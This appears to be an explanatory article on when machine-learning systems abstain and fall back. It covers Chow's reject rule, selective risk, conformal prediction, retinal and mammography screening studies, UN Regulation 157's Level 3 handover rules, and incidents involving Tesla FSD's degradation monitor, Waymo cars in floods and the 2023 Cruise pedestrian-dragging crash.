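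The investigation began in October 2024 with NHTSA's review of four crashes. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the first phase. It lists nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

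In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system either missed the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. On this account, recognition failed first, and the monitor did not detect the failure in time, which left the driver little chance to compensate. The agency describes these as concerns raised by the available data and has not reached a final finding.

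Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla claimed no such benefit for the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. When NHTSA closed the first phase, it noted that Tesla had said publicly in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

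Calculating the monitor's failure rate would require a count of the times it worked as well as the nine crashes, and nine may be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of what an outsider would need to judge the monitor, including its thresholds, its true and false positives, the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust, and the time between when an obstruction appears and when the system warns the driver. NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes made the system miss more. The same tradeoff between false alarms and misses lies behind the 50,000 flags. Drivers would soon learn to ignore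 a monitor that warned them whenever the sun was low, but one that warns rarely enough to be tolerable may give no warning in a dust cloud that hides a stopped car.

In the letter, the agency asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not include the document's conclusions, but a car without radar lacks one independent way to detect that its cameras have lost track of the vehicle ahead.

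Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA gave the company until September 23 to answer all or part of eight of the 24 questions, including those about the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the changes to the monitor (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December 2026, neither the agency nor Tesla had announced a recall over the monitor, and the investigation remained open.

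## Abstaining from an answer

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector protects people only if the system withholds its answer when the detector flags an input. A classifier with a reject option can either return one of its classes or abstain by returning none. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of input on which a model should abstain. Some are ambiguous because the classes overlap, such as an X-ray with a faint shadow that may or may not be pneumonia. Others are too different from the training examples. Developers can put a filter in front of any finished classifier to reject unfamiliar inputs, but the filter has no information about which familiar inputs the classifier gets wrong. A component that uses the classifier's output can also reject ambiguous inputs, if the confidence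 score it relies on is good.

### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when abstaining is worthwhile. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs $c$. If the classifier answers with class $k$, it is wrong with probability $1 - p_k$, so that is also the expected cost of the answer. The cheapest answer is therefore the class with the highest probability, and the classifier should abstain if even that answer costs more than $c$:

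$$1 - \max_k p_k > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_k p_k < 1 - c$$

The proof is short, as *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) points out. The overall loss is an average over inputs, and the decision on one input doesn't change the loss on any other. Choosing the option with the lower loss for each input therefore gives the lowest overall loss.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an abstention cost of 0.2, for which the classifier answers only if its top probability is at least 0.8. It would answer for the road user it labelled a pedestrian with probability 0.94. It would abstain on the chest X-ray with a 0.73 probability of pneumonia, because the expected cost of answering is 0.27, which is higher than the cost of abstaining. With two classes, the top probability is never below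 0.5, so a classifier never abstains if abstaining costs 0.5 or more.

In medicine, missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. The same reasoning works if the classifier compares the expected loss of each answer with the loss from abstaining. Suppose a missed pneumonia has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.1 and abstaining 0.05. If the probability of pneumonia is $p$, answering "no pneumonia" has an expected loss of $p$ and answering "pneumonia" has an expected loss of $0.1(1-p)$. Both exceed 0.05 when $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.5, so the classifier should abstain in that range. It should now answer "pneumonia" on the X-ray with a probability of 0.73, because the expected loss of that answer is only 0.027.

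The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. Suppose that after a scanner upgrade, the classifier is right on only 60% of the scans where its top probability is 0.94. The average loss from answering on those scans is then 0.40, twice the 0.2 loss from abstaining, but the classifier still answers because 0.94 is above the threshold.

The harm done by abstaining is also hard to measure, because it depends on what happens next. There is no common unit for comparing an hour of a radiologist's time with a missed cancer. For a self-driving car, an unclassified object matters less at the roadside than in the car's lane. The label "other" in Uber's Tempe software was something like a reject option, but the software then treated the object as stationary, so withholding a class did not make the car drive more cautiously.

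Instead of choosing a penalty for abstaining, developers can cap the error rate among answers and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, in which the system ranks inputs by expected loss and answers those below a cutoff. The three approaches differ only in where they put the cutoff and how they treat inputs exactly on it.

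### Selective risk and coverage

The selective risk is the error rate among the inputs that the classifier answers:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all answers given}}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 scans wrong, and the hospital withholds the classifier's answers on the 200 scans with the lowest confidence. If 35 of the errors are among those 200, 15 remain in the other 800 answers. If a distribution shift then raises the number of errors to 120, and only 30 are among the 200 withheld, 90 remain in the other 800.

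| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 scans | 50 | 120 |
| Errors among the 200 withheld | 35 | 30 |
| Errors among the 800 answers | 15 | 90 |
| Selective risk | 1.9% | 11.3% |
| Errors expected in 200 scans chosen at random | 10 | 24 |

Before the shift, the withheld scans contained three and a half times as many errors as the same number of randomly chosen scans would have. After the shift, they contained only a quarter more. Coverage is 80% in both cases, so a hospital that tracked only how often the classifier abstained would not notice the difference. The selective risk after the shift is more than twice the 5% error rate that the classifier had before the shift when it answered for every scan.

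The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold changes. In the example before the shift, the risk is 5% at full coverage and 1.9% at 80% coverage. A perfect confidence score would give the 50 misclassified scans the lowest confidence, so the classifier could answer 95% of the scans with no errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) attributes the gap between real classifiers and this ideal to labels that are inherently unpredictable from the image, a model too simple for the task, a confidence score that ranks inputs badly, too little data, and other factors, including distribution shift.

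They also show that recalibration, a common repair, does little to narrow the gap. Recalibration rescales a model's probabilities to match how often it is right. If the rescaling keeps higher scores above lower ones, the scans stay in nearly the same order, so a hospital that wants to withhold 200 scans would withhold almost the same 200 as before. Recalibration can still help a hospital that uses Chow's rule, because the rule compares the probability itself with a threshold.

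A measured selective risk can also be imprecise, because a good classifier makes few errors. With 15 errors in 800 answers, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 3.1%.

### Why a good detector can be bad at abstaining

A classifier can label an unfamiliar image correctly, so detecting OOD inputs is different from deciding when to abstain. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested the two abilities separately on ultrasound images of fetuses. Their main classifier identifies whether an image shows the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They also trained models on the same images to recognise the scanner, the type of image or the mother's body-mass group. Combining the four tasks with eight ways of measuring uncertainty and five random starting points gave 160 models.

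For the detection test, the team used images of the same four body parts from another hospital and from African clinics with less advanced scanners. The models trained to recognise scanners were best at telling these images from the familiar ones under almost every measure of uncertainty. A hospital would normally base its detector on the models trained to recognise body parts, but these were almost never the best. The body-part models did much better than the others in one of two tests with images of other body parts.

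The team then used each model's uncertainty to decide when the body-part classifier should abstain. The ranking reversed, and the body-part models' uncertainty generally gave higher accuracy than the scanner models' across the range of coverage. Wong and colleagues suggest this is because a classifier does not necessarily fail on a different dataset. If it is right on 90% of the images from a new scanner, rejecting them all withholds nine right answers for every wrong one.

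The team concludes that a hospital should choose a method based on what it will be used for. Finding out that a scanner has changed requires a good detector of unfamiliar images, while deciding which scans to pass to a doctor requires a score that predicts errors. The study covers one type of imaging and only classifier-based methods, so the ranking of methods may differ elsewhere, though the two tasks would still be different.

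### Conformal prediction

Neither Chow's rule nor a risk-coverage curve guarantees an error rate when the model's probabilities are wrong. Conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of classes instead of one class, still guarantees that the sets contain the true class with at least a stated probability, such as 90%. This guarantee does not cover the selective risk.

The usual method needs a trained classifier and $n$ labelled examples that the developers did not use to train it. For each of these examples the developers compute a score $s = 1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class $y$. A high score means that the classifier gave the truth a low probability. If $\alpha$ is the share of misses the developers will accept, they sort the scores and take the one at position

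$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold $q$. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score would be at most $q$. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90, so $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If $q$ is 0.6, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.4. An X-ray with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 gets the set {pneumonia}, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 gets both classes. If $q$ is 0.2, even the first X-ray gets an empty set, because neither class reaches 0.8.

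The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the labelled examples and the new input were equally likely to arrive in any order. The score of the new input's true class is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 99 old scores and itself. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true class. The guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are wrong, but a poor classifier produces larger sets.

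A distribution shift breaks the assumption that a new score is equally likely to take any place among the old ones. If an upgraded scanner makes the classifier less confident in the true class, new scores tend to be higher than the old ones. If 30% of them exceed the old threshold, the prediction sets contain the true class only 70% of the time, instead of the advertised 90%. A hospital can restore the guarantee by setting a new threshold on labelled scans from the upgraded scanner, or by weighting the old examples if it knows how the distribution changed.

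*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal sets to decide when to abstain. With two classes, the system answers when the set contains exactly one class and abstains when it contains both or neither. But the guarantee that 90% of sets contain the true class holds on average over all inputs, including those on which the system abstains. Suppose that, of 1,000 scans, 500 get a set with both classes and 500 get a set with one. The two-class sets always contain the true class, so all 100 misses that the guarantee allows could fall among the 500 scans the system answers, for a selective risk of 20%.

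Nor does the guarantee say which patients the misses affect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, examined this with models that predict whether a patient with lung cancer will die within two years. The models came from one group of patients, and the team applied them to another group with a lower death rate, in which 28 of 123 patients died. The system would "release" a patient without human review if the set contained only survival, and send everyone else to a person. The team repeatedly divided the patients at random, using 31 to correct the predicted risks for the new death rate, another 31 to set the conformal threshold and the remaining 61 to test the result. For a model based on clinical data and a target of 90%, the averages over 200 divisions were:

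| Method | Patients sent for review | Patients who died but whom the system released |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original risks | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, corrected risks | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate thresholds for death and survival | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The correction released 39% of the patients who went on to die, even though it was an improvement by the usual measures. It more than halved the number of reviews, and the sets still contained the true outcome for 91.0% of patients, compared with 91.7% before.

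This did not violate the conformal guarantee that the sets contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time, because the team had set the threshold on the new group and exchangeability held. If a share $\pi$ of patients die and the sets may miss the true outcome for a share $\alpha$ of all patients, every miss could be a patient who dies. The guarantee therefore ensures only that the sets contain the true outcome for at least a share $1 - \alpha/\pi$ of the patients who die. Here that is $1 - 0.10/0.228$, or 56%. This lower bound falls as the event becomes rarer, and it is zero at a prevalence of 10% or less.

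Using a separate threshold for each outcome protected the patients who died, but mainly by sending almost everyone to review. With a 90% target, the method needs at least nine deaths to set a threshold for death, and a random sample of 31 patients included about seven on average. With fewer than nine, the method includes death in every patient's prediction set, so it cannot release anyone without review. Even with 61 patients to set the thresholds, the system sent 85% for review.

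Li, Liu and colleagues also tested a model based on features of the scans. It would have released about 41% of the patients who died, whether or not the team corrected its predicted risks, so the correction was not always the cause of such errors. The study replayed the records of one small group, and no hospital used these sets to release anyone. The percentages may not hold elsewhere, but any hospital that wants to let software clear scans for a rare disease has to count how many diseased patients the software clears, and needs enough confirmed cases to do so.

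### Ungradable photographs of the retina

Software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, provides the most evidence on abstention in clinics. IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine, has a filter that checks the focus, colour balance, exposure and field of view of four photographs, and a separate algorithm that looks for the disease. If the photographs fail the check, staff can retake them or widen the patient's pupils with drops.

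In the trial behind the authorisation, staff at ten primary care sites used the system after four hours of training. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the system gave no result for 33 of the 852 patients with a reference diagnosis (4%) because of image quality. Among the other 819, it detected 173 of 198 cases of more than mild disease, and its sensitivity was 87.2% after statistical adjustment, above the target of 85%. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

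Ten of the 33 patients without a result also had the disease. If they count as missed, the system detected 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. If the clinic refers everyone without a result, 183 of the 208 reach a specialist, or 88%. A sensitivity that leaves out abstentions is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the clinic does with those patients.

The filter checks only whether the photographs are usable, so it does not reject a clear photograph of an eye with a different disease. The trial included 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system reported that it had not detected diabetic retinopathy in six of them. That result may be correct, but a patient could easily take it to mean that the eye is healthy.

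Abstention was far more common at a German diabetes centre that did not widen pupils. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared IDx-DR with ophthalmologists' examinations of 1,716 patients. Staff could not obtain the required photographs for 133 patients, and the software rejected the photographs of another 438 (25.5% of all patients). The system's sensitivity was 90.2% among the 1,145 patients who received an answer, but 52.7% among all 1,716 when missing results were counted as misses.

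The patients without a result were also more likely to have more than mild disease (about 23%, from the study's figures, compared with 16% of those with a result). Treating "no result" as "no disease" would have been a serious mistake. If the centre had referred everyone without a result, it would have missed only 18 of 313 cases but referred 900 patients, more than half.

A second program, RetCAD, gave a score for every patient with a photograph, even when it marked the quality as too low. In the same calculation, with its standard threshold, it would have led to only 369 referrals but missed 80 cases. Poschkamp and colleagues lowered its referral threshold, which raised its sensitivity from 70.4% to 93.6% but caused more false alarms. They chose the new threshold using the same patients they tested it on, so it may do worse on others.

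Many of IDx-DR's rejections seem to have been justified. An ophthalmologist who saw only the photographs could grade 71% of the patients, slightly more than the 67% for whom the software gave an answer. The remedy is probably better photographs rather than a more lenient filter. In the American trial, almost a quarter of patients needed drops to dilate their pupils before the software gave a result.

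### What rejected images cost in Thailand

Google tested its retinal system in 11 Thai clinics, where its researchers observed and interviewed nurses. Thailand wanted to screen 60% of its roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes each year but had only about 200 retina specialists. Nurses had been sending photographs away for grading, which could take up to ten weeks. The software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

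Google's eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google had trained it on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject poor ones, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those who could not take time off work or had no car. Nurses wasted time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye.

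*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), the Google team's own account, describes a tension between the model's quality thresholds and the images that clinics with few resources can produce. The filter withheld answers on poor images as intended, but the next step failed because a referral was expensive for the patient and specialists were scarce. If Thailand met its target and a fifth of the people screened needed a specialist solely because their images were poor, each of the 200 specialists would have about 2,700 extra patients a year.

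The study followed nurses' work and did not measure how many of the rejected images came from diseased eyes, so it cannot show whether a lower threshold would have been safe. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later Thai study of 7,651 patients, reported that 31.5% received a referral. That figure combines referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many resulted from abstention.

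More recent figures from India suggest that the problem persists. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) covers a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 people Google's system had screened there. Several of the researchers work for Google. The system rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, while a panel of human graders rejected 13.1%. Staff had already taken up to three photographs of each eye and used drops if all of them failed. The developers had set a strict quality threshold to keep the diagnoses accurate.

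Clinics referred every patient with an ungradable eye. According to the study, every patient in the sample with severe disease was referred, counting only those whose photographs human graders could assess, since nobody could confirm the disease in the others. Strict abstention seems to have been safe here, but if the sample is representative, it meant that clinics sent roughly 125,000 of the 600,000 people to a specialist without a diagnosis.

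Software can also abstain too rarely. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), human graders at an Indian health centre found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts. The software rejected only four, so it gave results for at least 46 eyes that the human graders would not assess. A hospital that judged the software only by its 99.5% coverage might mistake this problem for a strength.

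Published rejection rates vary too much for a single figure to be useful. The scoping review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable in several deployments, and that in one study software rejected 36% of images while an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. The studies differed in their cameras, use of pupil drops, patients' ages and quality thresholds. Many studies also leave rejected images out of their analysis, which makes the software look more useful than it would be in a clinic. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review that found about 31 such studies.

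### Reading only the confident mammograms

In mammography, most software gives every examination a score, so developers can let it act on the clearest cases and leave the rest to radiologists. A separate filter can also run before the scoring. Google Research's own account, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, describes 12 London sites where automated checks determined whether each examination was eligible for the software.

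The largest study of selective answers is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues published in 2025. It covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites, 260,739 of whom had an examination read with the software's support. The software labelled an examination normal if it was confident, raised an alert if it found the examination highly suspicious but a radiologist had judged it normal, and otherwise left it unclassified. It labelled more than half of the examinations normal, raised alerts on about 1.5% of those in the supported group, and left a large minority unlabelled. Two radiologists read every examination, so when the software abstained, they read the examination as usual.

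In the PRAIM study, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with software that often abstains and 5.7 without it. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups were not randomised, and the researchers had to adjust for differences between them. Some of the researchers worked for the software's maker. PRAIM is good evidence that a tool that often abstains can be useful in routine screening. It doesn't show how much the abstentions contributed, because no group used a version of the software that labelled every examination. It also didn't test whether radiologists could safely skip the examinations labelled normal.

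Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, examined a design in which software replaces radiologists on some examinations. They simulated this on 41,469 past examinations from the Dutch screening programme, using the software's decision when it was certain enough and the radiologists' original decision otherwise. Radiologists would have had to read about 62% of the examinations, with nearly the same cancer detection and screening recall rates as when two radiologists read them all. The software performed better on the examinations where it was certain, with an area under the curve of 0.96, compared with 0.87 on the others.

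This result comes from old examinations in one country, and it depends on the classifier's certainty still indicating how likely it is to be right. ProFound AI gave lower scores to images from Philips machines. A system that cleared examinations with very low scores would therefore have abstained less often on those images, when it should have abstained more often.

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same penalty, but passing a scan to a clinician helps only if the clinician is more likely than the software to be right. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google presented in 2023, accounts for this. It learns from past cases that record the software's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true outcome. For each range of scores, it estimates whether the software or the clinicians did better and relies on the better one for new cases in that range.

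In a retrospective test on British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with two human readers and arbitration, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% when paired with three of five commercial programs. Google developed the method and ran the tests. CoDoC's score ranges also come from past images. If a software upgrade raised all the scores, as one did in Grampian, a healthy scan's score could move into a range where CoDoC uses the software's result instead of deferring to the doctors.

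### Unequal effects of abstention

Abstention can raise average accuracy and still make the classifier less accurate for some patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports that abstention widened accuracy gaps between groups on all five datasets tested. One dataset contained 156,848 chest X-rays and was used to test detection of pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. As with collapsed lungs, the classifier can learn to recognise the chest tube used in treatment and then do badly on untreated patients.

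The errors on these patients are often confident, because the shortcut points clearly to the wrong answer. Suppose the classifier is right on 40 of 100 untreated patients and on 855 of 900 others. The hospital withholds the least confident answers, of which 20 are right and 10 wrong for untreated patients, and 65 are right and 35 wrong for the others. Accuracy on the remaining answers rises from 89.5% to 93.1% overall and from 95% to 98.8% for the others, but it falls from 40% to 29% for untreated patients, even though the hospital has withheld 30% of the answers about them.

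Jones and colleagues proved when this reversal happens for a common family of symmetric confidence distributions, including bell curves. Abstention improves accuracy for a group if the classifier is right more than half the time for that group without abstaining, and worsens it if the classifier is right less than half the time. In their tests, a classifier of hair colour in photographs became steadily less accurate for its worst group as it abstained more. On the chest X-rays, accuracy for the worst group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

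Abstention can raise accuracy for every group but raise it least for the group with the lowest accuracy. On a language task, reducing coverage (the share of inputs the classifier answers) from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

Abstention did not have this effect when the classifier was already about equally accurate for all groups. The researchers trained new models to minimise the error of the worst group instead of the average error. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst group on every dataset, at close to the rate expected if it affected all groups equally. Small gaps remained on the chest X-rays and one other dataset. The method needs training data that record each patient's group, and a hospital may not know which groups matter until it has found the shortcut.

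Groups can also differ in how often they get an answer. In the Indian study, Google's system rejected the photographs of 32.5% of patients over 60 as ungradable, compared with 14.9% of younger patients. Human graders also had more trouble with older patients' photographs, plausibly because of cataracts and small pupils, so lowering the quality threshold might only replace missing answers with wrong ones. Even if the answers are equally accurate at every age, older patients have to make the extra trip to a specialist about twice as often.

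## Safe fallback when the system stops trusting its answer

When retinal software withholds an answer, the patient gets a referral. This is safe if a specialist can see the patient soon, but not if the nearest appointment is months away. A common argument for abstention overlooks this dependence on what happens next:

1. The system notices when its answer is unreliable.
2. It stops acting on that answer.
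3. The state it falls back to is safe.
4. Therefore, abstention is safe.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but each can fail separately. Even if each held in 95% of the cases where the earlier ones held, all three would hold in only about 86%. Detectors often miss unfamiliar inputs. The later steps, such as stopping a car or giving a scan to a doctor, seem simpler but have also failed.

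### Who takes over from a driving system

J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines levels of driving automation that differ in who has to act when the system cannot continue. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's FSD, the system steers and controls the speed, but a person supervises it and is still the driver. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), which covers such systems, leaves the driver responsible throughout. The fallback is therefore the driver, who has to notice the problem whether or not the system warns them.

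At Level 3 an automated driving system (ADS) does the driving, and the person may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) describes this person as receptive to the system's requests and to evident failures. A Level 3 car may sometimes pull over without help, but this is not guaranteed, for example if it fails on a bridge with no shoulder, as SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) explains. At Level 4 the ADS must reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help. Waymo's and Cruise's driverless cars are Level 4.

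According to Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, driving and performing the fallback are separate abilities under J3016, and a system can have one without the other. A good record in normal driving is therefore little evidence that the fallback works, because the system may rarely have used it.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the most detailed public rules for a Level 3 fallback. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

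The procedure starts when the system detects an event it cannot handle. The regulation's examples include road construction, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. The system must immediately issue a transition demand, which uses a visual signal and a sound or vibration to alert the driver to take over. For an event known in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

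Within four seconds the system must escalate the demand and, if the car is moving, add a warning that the driver can feel. If the driver still does not respond, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the manoeuvre can begin at once. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. It must not move off again without manual input.

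The system has to keep driving while it waits for the driver. It may slow down but may not stop unless the situation requires it. At a speed $v$ of 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the highest the regulation allows, a car that waits for a time $t$ of ten seconds and then brakes at a rate $a$ of 4 m/s² travels

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 361 + 163 = 524 \text{ metres}$$

At 60 km/h the distance is about 200 metres, and the system keeps acting on its answer for most of it. Software can withhold its answer about a scan because the scan won't change, but a moving car must keep working out where the lane is and whether it is clear. Even the minimum risk manoeuvre depends on perception, since the car has to check for approaching traffic before it crosses to the shoulder.

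Waiting for the driver is reasonable if the problem is far ahead or affects only part of what the system has to recognise. For closer hazards, the regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre. If braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision, the system must brake as hard as necessary, or steer around the hazard, without waiting for the driver. This requires the system to have detected the hazard, so it does not help if the system has mistaken a fallen load for empty road.

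The regulation also requires the system to check that the driver is available. If fewer than two signs, such as blinking and head movement, have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds, the system warns the driver. If the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who loses consciousness could therefore travel for 55 seconds before the minimum risk manoeuvre begins, although the system may react sooner. This delay is tolerable as long as the system can handle the road, but if it meets something unfamiliar during that time, the driver will be unable to take over.

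The original regulation, in force since January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but a system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre. The summaries of four later supplements on GlobalAutoRegs' tracking page, *UN R157* (2022), list no change to the times allowed for the driver. A further supplement, which went forward for a vote in June 2026, would exempt lane keeping systems approved under a new general regulation for automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026).

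A UN forum approved that broader regulation in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on July 30, and the regulation becomes final unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed and kept going. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

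According to Waymo, recognition worked and the ADS had the information it needed to stop, but it only reduced speed. Waymo described this as a defect on higher-speed roads and left the field for its cause blank. The planner may have given too much weight to the risk of the car being hit from behind if it stopped.

Chow's reasoning about when to abstain applies here too. If stopping has an expected loss of 1 and driving into impassable water has a loss of 50, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds 2%. Slowing down makes most collisions less severe, but it is a poor compromise here because deep water can carry away a slow car too.

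Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change what a car would do if it reached deep water, so safety depended on people or forecasts predicting the flood.

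That did not happen in Atlanta a month later. On May 20, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo monitors these alerts to plan its response to floods. The company called the storm "unpredicted and rapid", according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Another Waymo got stuck three times with one of the newspaper's videographers aboard, and a 20-minute trip took two and a half hours.

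Accounts differ on how the empty car behaved. In a statement quoted by CBT News, Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* says it drove into standing water and got stuck. The car did better than the one in San Antonio if it stopped before reaching the water, but it may have repeated the same failure if it stopped in the water. The Next Web also calls the interim remedy a software patch that failed, but the filing describes limits on where and when the cars could drive.

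Waymo then suspended service in five cities because of the flood risk, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Suspending service means the cars don't have to recognise floodwater, but someone has to make that decision before the rain starts. In its May filing, Waymo listed the final remedy as still in development, and later that month it was still working on software updates for flooded roads.

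### The Cruise car that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco stopped, then caused further injury by carrying out a fallback. The main public evidence is a technical investigation that Cruise commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent's report appeared with a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, as Smith (2024) notes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline. Koopman is a critic of the industry and worked from a partly redacted copy.

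A pedestrian was crossing the road against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her towards the Cruise car. Exponent's reconstruction, as Koopman presents it, gives these times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian, in view of a Cruise camera |
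| −2.0 | The ADS loses its continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The ADS sends braking and steering commands, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the ADS registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | The ADS enters a degraded mode because a wheel is slipping |
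| 8.8 | The car stops again, after dragging her about 20 feet |

She survived with serious injuries. Exponent found that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. But Koopman points out that 4.8 seconds before impact, the ADS's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were already consistent with a collision. Exponent also calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her by braking when she entered its lane.

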